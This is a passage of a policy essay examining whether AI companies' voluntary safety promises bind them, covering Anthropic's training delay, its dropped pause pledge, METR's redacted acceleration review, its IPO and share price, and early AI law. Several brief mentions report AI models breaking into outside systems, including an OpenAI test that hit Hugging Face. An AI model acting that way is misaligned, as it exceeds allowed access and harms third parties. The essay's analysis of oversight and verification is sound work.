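The lack of a regulator is probably the most important difference. The government's review of new models is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump has announced plans for an AI czar, and several oversight bills were pending in the House in September. The government can intervene in an emergency, as it did when it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, but it has no inspectors who regularly visit every company and can shut down an unsafe operation.

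Outsiders also have much less safety data on AI companies than on chemical companies. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because US law made companies report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI companies publish no comparable record of their safety over time, so in ten years researchers might be unable to tell whether companies with embedded evaluators had become safer than those without them.

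If an inspector from the nuclear institute finds a serious fault and the utility refuses to fix it, the institute can go to the regulator. An evaluator inside Anthropic that finds a serious problem can raise it with the company or, if its agreement allows, tell the public. A law based on Amodei's five principles would give evaluators much of the authority they lack. It would also stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement when it chose.

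## Whether the promises bind

Until a law requires an AI company to keep its promises, they bind it only as far as breaking them would hurt it. A prudent company has reason to make its promises hard to break. A company that wants credit for a delay it couldn't have avoided, or wants to hold off a law, has reason to make its promises look firmer than they are. A company that hopes to burden its rivals would like rules that bind them more tightly than itself.

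### When a promise is informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. He answered that the claim becomes believable when it comes with something less able people find harder to get, such as a degree. If studying is so hard for them that the higher wage is not worth the effort, only able applicants will graduate. Employers can then use the degree to identify able applicants, even if its holders learned nothing useful. Economists call such evidence a costly signal.

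Suppose that investors, recruits and lawmakers give a company a benefit worth 10 units if they believe it is careful. A careful company would lose 6 units by keeping a promise to delay a model, and a careless one would lose 14, because the careful company wanted to do much of the safety work anyway. Promising would therefore leave the careful company 4 units better off and the careless one 4 units worse off, so only the careful company promises, and outsiders can believe the promise.

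This works only if the reward lies between the two costs. Neither company would promise if the reward were 5, and both would if it were 16. Outsiders could then no longer tell the companies' motives apart, but safety would benefit because the careless company would also delay its model.

If nobody can check whether a company delays anything, making a promise requires only writing an essay and facing some awkward questions, a burden of, say, 3 for careful and careless companies alike. Both will make the promise, so outsiders can't use it to tell them apart. Outsiders who see this may reward the promise less. But if they think half of all companies are careful and cut the reward from 10 to 5, it still exceeds the burden of 3, so both kinds of company will keep making promises.

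A careless company also loses little by delaying if it is waiting for chips anyway, so even a publicly visible delay is good evidence of care only if the company could have gone ahead.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights and report on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 items and scored each company 1 or 0 on each. A company scored 1 only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept the promise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the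 whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The highest-scoring commitment was to label AI-generated sound and images, at 92 percent, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate them. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

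Some of the individual items show which promises the companies found easiest to keep:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

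All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. They all got credit for the forum because they had joined a consortium run by a government institute, but far fewer showed that they had shared any information.

The scores measure disclosure, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and apart from public reporting, it never promised to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues found that the companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the next group 45 percent. They suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody can tell from these data what the companies would have done without signing, so even a high score doesn't prove that the promise changed anything.

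Anthropic and two other companies shared the top score for weight security, with two items out of three. Less than two years later, Anthropic judged its protection too weak to begin training its next model. The two judgements are compatible because more capable models need better protection, but a good score in 2024 was little indication of whether the company would be ready in 2026.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

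Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments because they set out which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

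Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept. Few companies specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, and without that threshold, outsiders cannot show that a company failed to pause when it should have.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies' conduct more broadly, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in December 2025, the highest grade of any company. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it was likely to grade those plans strictly. Strictness doesn't explain the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave, because they used standards that other industries already meet. Both ratings came out before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

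### Exceptions for rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and satisfy itself that it was not meaningfully increasing the danger of severe harm. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy already contained a similar clause. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

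The argument for such a clause is good when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, Anthropic's safeguards will stop few of them. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because each company adds its own risk. Suppose an unguarded model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and a guarded one has almost none. With two unguarded models, the chance of a disaster is just under 4 percent. If one company keeps its safeguards, the chance falls to about 2 percent, even if the other company has none.

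The clause also makes the promise less binding on a careless company, which can usually point to a rival that looks worse. OpenAI's conditions would make it harder to use that excuse if someone else judged whether the company had met them, but OpenAI reserved that judgement for itself.

### The dropped pledge to pause

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

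Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear-cut than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. It has replaced the pledge with safety roadmaps, which set out goals, and regular reports on its models' risks.

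These are the reasons a sincere company would give in the two-company game, where a company that paces itself while its rival races scores 1 instead of 4. Dropping the pledge is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic never meant it. But this competition was easy to foresee in 2023. A pledge to pause is useful only when a company would otherwise want to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one in the month it first had Mythos-class models. Nobody has shown that the two events were connected.

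Anthropic had revised a promise before. In 2023 it committed to define ASL-4, the fourth level of its safety scale, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had still not published everything it had promised about ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, though the original promise had also covered tests for early warning signs. The main public list of revisions did not mention the change, which appeared only in a marked-up PDF.

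Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had already defended revisable promises in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He argued that mature risk management could take decades to develop and that AI will advance too quickly for companies to wait that long. He suggested that critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

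Karnofsky's approach is a sensible way to learn, but it makes the promises much less useful to anyone who has to rely on them. If a company may rewrite a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, a careless company can make the same commitment. It suits promises about method, such as which tests to run, better than promises about whether to stop.

The risk reports have at least given outsiders something to check. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since. A company that only wanted to reassure people would hardly have welcomed that review, though the criticism did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

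Anthropic delayed a training run in November even though its policy no longer contained a firm pledge to pause. A company's actions, if outsiders can see them, are better evidence of restraint than its promises.

### Checking the measures of November 2026

Outsiders never knew the original date of the training run, and Tech Trenches notes that they will not learn the day pretraining starts either. It still argues, with good reason, that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in the prospectus about the delay would have carried legal risk.

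Anthropic also decides when the work is good enough for pretraining to begin, and WPXI mentions no test the work must pass first. Small-scale research and development continues in the meantime, according to Mynavi News.

The 14-day wait leaves even more to the company's judgement. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and so have to wait. Safety research is exempt once staff have found the model safe for internal use, but much of this research also makes models more useful. A team teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably could honestly call its work either alignment or product improvement. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge such cases, but contains no promise that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model.

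Anthropic might have waited some of those days even without the rule. If it normally tests a new model for a week before its researchers can use it, the two-week rule adds only one week. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time and has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Outsiders cannot independently check that postponement either.

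The embedded evaluators could eventually check all of this. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) gives the terms Amodei offered in September. Evaluators would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company badges and computers, and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

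That exception could be large, because the most useful evidence about an AI company is often commercially sensitive. If an evaluator found that Anthropic had used a new model for forbidden research on day five, the finding would be unfavourable, and the proof might include details of the research. Readers would have to trust the evaluator if Anthropic removed only the proof, and the promise would mean little if Anthropic could remove the finding as well. METR worked at Anthropic this autumn under a different agreement, but that work shows how much a company can remove from a report it invited.

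### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It published the results on 5 November. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and efficiency gains, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

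The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a pace equal to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. After considering the other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

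METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI use in research accounted for about 80 percent of it, though it stressed that this number was very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because they came from informal polls on Slack, and because faster coding by individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

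The estimate has other weaknesses. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, so real progress on messier work may be slower. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. But automating more of the research could speed things up further. METR found no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would clearly stop this in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of these limits had changed several times during the work.

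Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that redactions existed, what kind of access it had received and which findings depended on hidden material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company could use either to hide almost any detail about how it builds its models.

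KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR still appears to judge the companies independently. It said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It knew this because Anthropic had also given it a private version of the report and other internal data. Without that access, the public would have had only the August account.

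The finding may also matter for Anthropic's remaining commitments. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish, the officer responsible for that policy, promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against it, so the company itself would be judging whether it had reached the threshold.

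METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has broken its promise on pacing. Most of the year the estimate covers came before Amodei's September essay, in which he gave this same acceleration as a reason to slow down, and METR finished its work before the measures of 30 November. But one of the unreleased models METR examined finished training in September or October, so Anthropic was still completing new models around the time Amodei called for a slower pace.

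The announced six-week delay can do little on its own to slow Anthropic down. If the company is moving at twice its old speed and the delay stops all progress, which is a generous assumption, it would still get 46 weeks of double-speed progress in a year. That equals 92 weeks at the old rate, instead of 104, so it would still be moving almost 1.8 times as fast as before. To return to the old rate through pauses alone, it would have to stop for 26 weeks of every year. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, it would need to stop for 12 weeks, and if it is 3 times, about 35.

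Anthropic can therefore be improving its models more slowly than it otherwise would have, yet still much faster than a year ago. Amodei's phrase in September was "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", which most people would take to mean that the rate should fall. METR could test whether it has fallen by repeating its measurement with the same index in 2027, but to find out whether the new measures slowed Anthropic, it would still have to estimate how fast the company would have gone without them.

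### What would make a promise binding

A company could publish the planned start date of a training run before it delays the run. If Anthropic had announced in the summer that it would begin pretraining in November, everyone could have seen it miss the date. An announcement would also inform competitors, so the company might prefer to give the date to an evaluator, who would publish it afterwards. It could do the same with the security and alignment tests it expects the next model to pass, so it could not lower its standard in January without anyone knowing.

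Outside verification need not take much work. To check the 14-day wait, an evaluator would need a record of every job that used the new model and permission to examine some of them. If 5 percent of the jobs labelled as safety research were really capabilities work, a random sample of 60 would include at least one mislabelled job about 95 percent of the time. The evaluator would also need to be able to report a breach without asking Anthropic which details were sensitive.

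Penalties would deter a company that means to break its promise, if they were large enough. In the earlier example, a careless company that promises and does nothing pays 3 and collects 10, a profit of 7. If evaluators catch half of all breaches, only a penalty of more than 14 will deter it. If they catch nine in ten, a penalty of 8 is enough, so better inspection allows smaller fines. False accusations can also deter careful companies from promising. A careful company gains 4 by keeping its promise, but with a penalty of 14 and a 30 percent chance of being falsely accused, its expected penalty is 4.2, so it would do better to promise nothing.

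A company could create such a penalty by contract, for example by depositing money that it would forfeit if an independent arbiter found a breach. A law could instead fine the company for breaching its own published framework, but the company would then have a reason to promise less in it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can keep its more ambitious promises in the policy, which carries less legal risk.

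Companies will still need to correct bad commitments, as Karnofsky argues. They could keep the freedom to do so while promising that a weaker rule will take effect only six months after they publish it. Under such a clause, Anthropic's pledge to pause would have lasted until late August 2026 and would still have applied when the company released Fable 5 in June.

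## Whether investors and customers reward restraint

A company that profits from holding back needs no penalty to keep its word. In the two-company game, both companies would pace if customers, recruits and investors favoured the careful one by more than 3 points. Anthropic's stock market listing offers some evidence on whether they do, because the company had to explain its caution to people valuing its shares.

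### How restraint could pay for itself

Restraint can prevent accidents that a company would have to pay for. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, quoted in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thinks investors should worry less about humanity's future than about whether misbehaving models will stop AI companies from growing.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sees a 2 percent chance that its next model will cause an incident costing it $200 billion. If six weeks of extra work would halve that chance, the work would save an expected $2 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. If a new model would raise revenue at that level by 20 percent, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, slightly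 less than it saved. If the chance of an incident were 1 percent, the delay would save an expected $1 billion and would probably lose money overall.

Competitors also get some of the benefit of a company's restraint. Anthropic warned investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. If an incident at one company would cost each of five companies $200 billion, the careful company's six-week delay is worth $2 billion to itself and $8 billion to its four rivals. If the delay cost the company $3 billion, its shareholders would lose $1 billion on average, even though the five companies together would gain $7 billion.

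Business customers may also pay more for a supplier they trust, since they give AI agents access to their code, records and payments. Recruits may prefer a careful employer, as Amodei says they do. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee, according to prospectus figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Fifty extra recruits would add far less than the $330 million a year this average implies, because much of the revenue depends on chips and models that recruits don't bring with them.

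The remaining benefit is a lighter or more predictable legal burden. A company that already tests its models will spend less to comply with a law that requires testing. Predictable rules are valuable to Anthropic because the company has committed $895.4 billion, mostly to computing, under contracts that run as late as 2045. If it were suddenly ordered to withdraw a model, it would lose income and still owe those payments.

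The same bills make it dangerous to fall behind. About $69.8 billion comes due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets even before its listing, so it can afford a six-week delay but not several years of selling second-rate models.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June, published its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Risks took up 93 of the public version's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus.

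In a draft IPO filing that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic said it believed that building safe AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It also called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear, but didn't say how much it spent. Anthropic had separately disclosed that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

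In its October filing, Anthropic admitted that safety measures could slow its progress and warned that pauses such as its recent delay to pretraining could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It gave no figure for the potential cost.

Five weeks later Amodei described the delay as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted by WPXI). Tech Trenches sums up the contrast with the prospectus as "Same fact, two audiences." The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay, while Amodei added alignment and said the delay would last at least until January. He acknowledged that six weeks was substantial in such a close race. In a note to the essay he added that smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time but far from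 all of it, according to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

The contrast is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers list everything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A delay can also be good for safety even if it is bad for shareholders.

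Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If its managers had been sure that investors would pay extra for restraint, they would have had good reason to emphasize both. But they may only have been careful, since a promise in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit.

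Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), the company has to balance shareholders' interests against the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The requirement protects directors who approve a costly delay but doesn't oblige them to approve one. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance.

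Ordinary shareholders in Anthropic can't vote to end its restraint. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. An investor who dislikes the restraint can only offer less for the shares or sell them.

Investors sought a lower valuation for Anthropic before its listing, but apparently not because of its training delay. Asianet Newsable cites a Wall Street Journal report of 2 November that institutions wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion, down from the $2 trillion discussed earlier. They mentioned volatile markets, too much exposure to AI, the political backlash against data centres and doubts about when the big technology companies would profit from AI. Anthropic had disclosed the delay a week before, but it was not among the reported concerns. The sources were unnamed and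 the list may be incomplete, but it gives no evidence that investors rewarded or punished restraint.

The longer record is no clearer. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in September 2023, when it first promised to pause, according to itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Its last private funding round, after it had dropped the pledge, valued it at $965 billion. Investors evidently did not mind the change much, but revenue had grown 12-fold in 2025 alone, and growth that fast would hide the effect of almost any view they took of a safety policy.

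### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of Amodei's second essay, up 15.9 percent from $91.88. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives the company a market value of about $1.6 trillion at a price of $121.04, which implies that the rise added roughly $190 billion.

Economists use an event study to estimate how much of such a gain came from a piece of news. They first work out what the share would probably have done on an ordinary day with the same market movements, and subtract that from what it did:

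*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here *β* measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and *α* is its usual daily return when the market is flat. A share with a *β* of 2 tends to rise 2 percent when the market rises 1 percent.

The market rose on 30 November as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) gives gains of 1.45 percent for the Nasdaq Composite index and 0.64 percent for the S&P 500. With *α* set to zero, the results are:

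| Market index and assumed *β* | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, *β* = 1 | 0.64% | 15.2% |
| Nasdaq, *β* = 1 | 1.45% | 14.4% |
| Nasdaq, *β* = 2 | 2.90% | 13.0% |
| Nasdaq, *β* = 3 | 4.35% | 11.5% |

The market's general rise therefore explains little of the gain under any reasonable *β*, but crediting the rest to restraint would be a mistake.

The size of the gain is a reason for doubt. Suppose investors valued Anthropic as if it had a 20 percent chance of being ruined by an accident. For greater safety alone to raise the share price by 13 percent, the essay would have had to persuade them that the chance had fallen below 10 percent. Very few people could have believed that a six-week delay and some staff transfers would halve the risk.

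### Other reasons for the rise

In *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), Craig MacKinlay suggests estimating *α* and *β* from, for example, the 120 trading days before the event. Anthropic's shares had traded for six days, and those days were wild:

| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| 19 November | Issued at $83, first trade at $111.50 |
| 24 November | Below $83 for the first time |
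| 25 November | Low of $73.85 |
| 27 November | Close of $91.88, up about 11% |
| 30 November | Close of $106.45, up 15.9% |
| 3 December | Close of $121.04, up 8.3% |

Most of these prices come from *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). The shares rose 11 percent on the trading day before the essay and 8 percent three days after it, so 30 November came during a rebound.

If the share's ordinary daily returns had a standard deviation of 8 percent, an abnormal return of 14.4 percent would be 1.8 standard deviations from zero. Researchers usually require about 2 before they call a move unusual, but they should require about 2.8 when they have only five earlier daily returns from which to estimate the standard deviation.

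Many index funds also had to buy Anthropic shares by the close on 30 November, because MSCI, whose indexes they copy, was adding the company on 1 December. These funds buy whatever the price, and few shares were available. The $81 billion offering at $83 a share was about 980 million shares, or around 7 percent of the company.

Investors had known about the MSCI decision since at least 20 November, when 东方财富网's *MSCI将于12月1日把Anthropic纳入大盘股指数* (2026) reported it, and some would have bought early to sell to the funds later. In theory, that should have spread the effect over the preceding days, and may help explain the 11 percent rise on the Friday. Andrei Shleifer found in *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?* (1986) that companies joining the S&P 500 gained about 3 percent when the news came out. An effect of that size would leave most of Anthropic's gain unexplained. Joining an index doesn't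 guarantee a gain either. SpaceX fell almost 7 percent when it entered the Nasdaq-100 in July.

The Nasdaq-100 may have affected demand for Anthropic's shares too. Under a rule introduced in May, Nasdaq assesses a newly listed company at the end of its seventh trading day, which for Anthropic was 30 November. The company was about 16 times the minimum size, so traders could expect its admission before Nasdaq announced it on 3 December. JPMorgan estimated that index funds would then have to buy about $12.7 billion of shares, roughly an eighth of those sold in the offering.

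The timing of the day's gain fits a mixture of causes. The shares were up more than 3 percent before trading opened, which EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) linked to the index change. They were up about 7 percent at the open, 11.4 percent shortly after 1 p.m. in New York and 15.9 percent at the close. Investors had the essay's main points by the morning, and a simple headline seldom takes six hours to affect a price. The steady climb towards the close looks more like funds buying or traders joining a rally.

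Nolan also reports rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims overblown. Anthropic did publish research that week on flaws in some newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). Rumours of such a powerful capability could easily excite investors.

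An event study also needs an event that surprises investors. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew that Anthropic had put off pretraining by more than a month. The new information on 30 November was the later date, the staff transfers, the 14-day wait, the hold on releases and the proposals for a law. Investors may have liked any one of these and disliked the others. They may also have rewarded something other than restraint, either because they took the caution as a hint that the next model would be very good or because they reasoned that chips not needed for pretraining could serve paying customers until January.

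Tech Trenches, which also mentions the MSCI purchases, concludes only that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". Even that is slightly too strong, because a 2 percent drop caused by the delay would have been undetectable among such large swings. A severe drop is unlikely, though, because if the delay had lowered the price by 10 percent, everything else would have had to raise it by more than a quarter that day.

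Shares in chip companies also rose on 30 November. If investors had expected Amodei to slow the whole industry, they would have had reason to sell shares in its suppliers.

The first essay came out on a Saturday, so researchers could study its effect on established companies using share prices from Monday 14 September. Anthropic had not listed yet, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon had years of returns from which to estimate *β*. If investors believed there would be a slowdown, Nvidia's share price should have suffered, because developers who train less need fewer chips. The effect on Google is harder to predict, because Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it. Such a study would reveal more about joint restraint than about one company acting alone, because rival chief executives had already endorsed the essay.

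If Anthropic extends the training delay in January, a steady share price after the announcement would be much better evidence that investors tolerate unilateral restraint than the jump in November was. The extension would be bad news for sales, and by then the shares will have traded for more than a month and both index changes will be over.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI, like Anthropic, filed confidentially for a listing in June, but it has not gone ahead. Altman called going public this year "ill-advised", and the L.A. Times reports that he signalled the decision to hold off amid mounting safety risks.

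Altman said that safety problems had made it a bad time to sell shares. This supports part of the case for restraint, because it suggests that accidents lose a company money, or at least make money harder to raise, but it doesn't show that investors reward a company for holding back. A listed company that repeatedly pauses training also has to explain the pauses to shareholders every quarter, and OpenAI may have preferred to make such decisions in private.

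Yeni Şafak gives a more ordinary motive, that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic before its own listing in 2027. Waiting made sense under either motive. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, yet the company completed the largest offering on record, so safety incidents did not keep every company from listing.

### What business customers choose

Mark Zuckerberg argues against a coordinated slowdown on the grounds that buyers already punish unsafe products. The argument is good when the buyer suffers the harm. A bank whose AI agent deletes records or leaks passwords will change supplier, and other banks will hear about it. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers without long-term contracts, so the company could lose a lot of money by disappointing just those two.

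Customers notice unreliable models. One customer wrote in Tech Trenches that he went back to Claude Opus 4.5 after its successor stopped following his instructions, and that for most of the year he avoided whichever model was newest. Following instructions is part of alignment, so in this respect buyers and safety researchers want the same thing.

There is less evidence that customers choose a supplier for its restraint. InterCapital, an investment firm with an interest in promoting Anthropic, says the company's legal form, its trust and its published safety research help it win business in regulated industries. But the firm lists coding ability first among Claude's selling points, and cites surveys that give Claude 42 to 54 percent of business coding work, against about 21 percent for OpenAI. Those shares don't show whether customers chose Claude for its carefulness or its quality, because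 customers consider it both careful and good at programming.

Figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, have the same problem. Open models handled 13 percent of its text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Its customers must therefore have paid, on average, at least nearly twice as much as everyone else on the platform for the same amount of text. They valued something about Claude, but most of the traffic had gone to cheap models whose safeguards a user can remove.

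The third quarter was a rough test of Zuckerberg's claim. After the Hugging Face break-in, customers who punish unsafe companies had a good reason to leave OpenAI. Instead, Mowshowitz writes, Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, and its growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent. He blames unpopular versions of Opus, problems with how Fable retained customers' data, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had also cut its prices in July to a fifth of their previous level. Price and quality seem to have mattered more than the summer's incidents, though Anthropic had break-ins of its own, so customers were not choosing between a safe supplier and an unsafe one.

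The Pentagon, a very large customer, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk this year because the company refused to remove guardrails from its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Amodei says the dispute cost Anthropic money, as did its refusal to sell to Chinese companies and its strict filtering of questions about biology.

Zuckerberg's argument is weakest where the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face, the victim of an OpenAI test, could not protect itself by choosing a different supplier. Suppose an AI agent saves a business $100,000 a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a break-in that costs the business $1 million and other people $20 million. After subtracting $10,000 in expected losses from break-ins, the business is $90,000 a year better off. A safer agent that never causes break-ins but costs $30,000 more a year would leave it $70,000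 better off. A well-informed buyer will choose the dangerous agent, even though it costs outsiders an expected $200,000 a year.

If the supplier had to compensate those outsiders, it would need to charge about $200,000 more for the dangerous agent, and the business would buy the safe one.

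## What voluntary restraint has done to AI law since 2023

Voluntary restraint might prevent AI laws, or it might give lawmakers a text to copy. It might do both, if lawmakers copy a company's safety policy when they would otherwise have written something stricter. So it matters what companies were doing before each law, what the law added, and what companies tried to get removed from it.

### Biden's commitments and the order that followed

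The Biden administration treated AI companies' 2023 voluntary commitments as a stopgap. When eight companies joined the original seven that September, the White House (2023) presented the commitments as immediate steps to take while it moved "urgently on regulatory action". The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

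On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training runs, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. Developers had already promised to run the tests and protect the weights, so the order added only the duty to report. Few companies had shown that they were already sharing such information with governments.

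Officials kept preparing to do more after companies made voluntary commitments. When Apple signed the commitments in July 2024, the White House (2024) also reported hiring more than 200 people to work on AI across the government. Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order in January 2025, after campaigning against it as an obstacle to innovation. But lawmakers used its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in California's frontier law, a Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act.

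Congress passed no AI safety law in those years, and the commitments may have made it easier to wait. But Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, without any such commitments to justify the delay.

### Europe's code of practice

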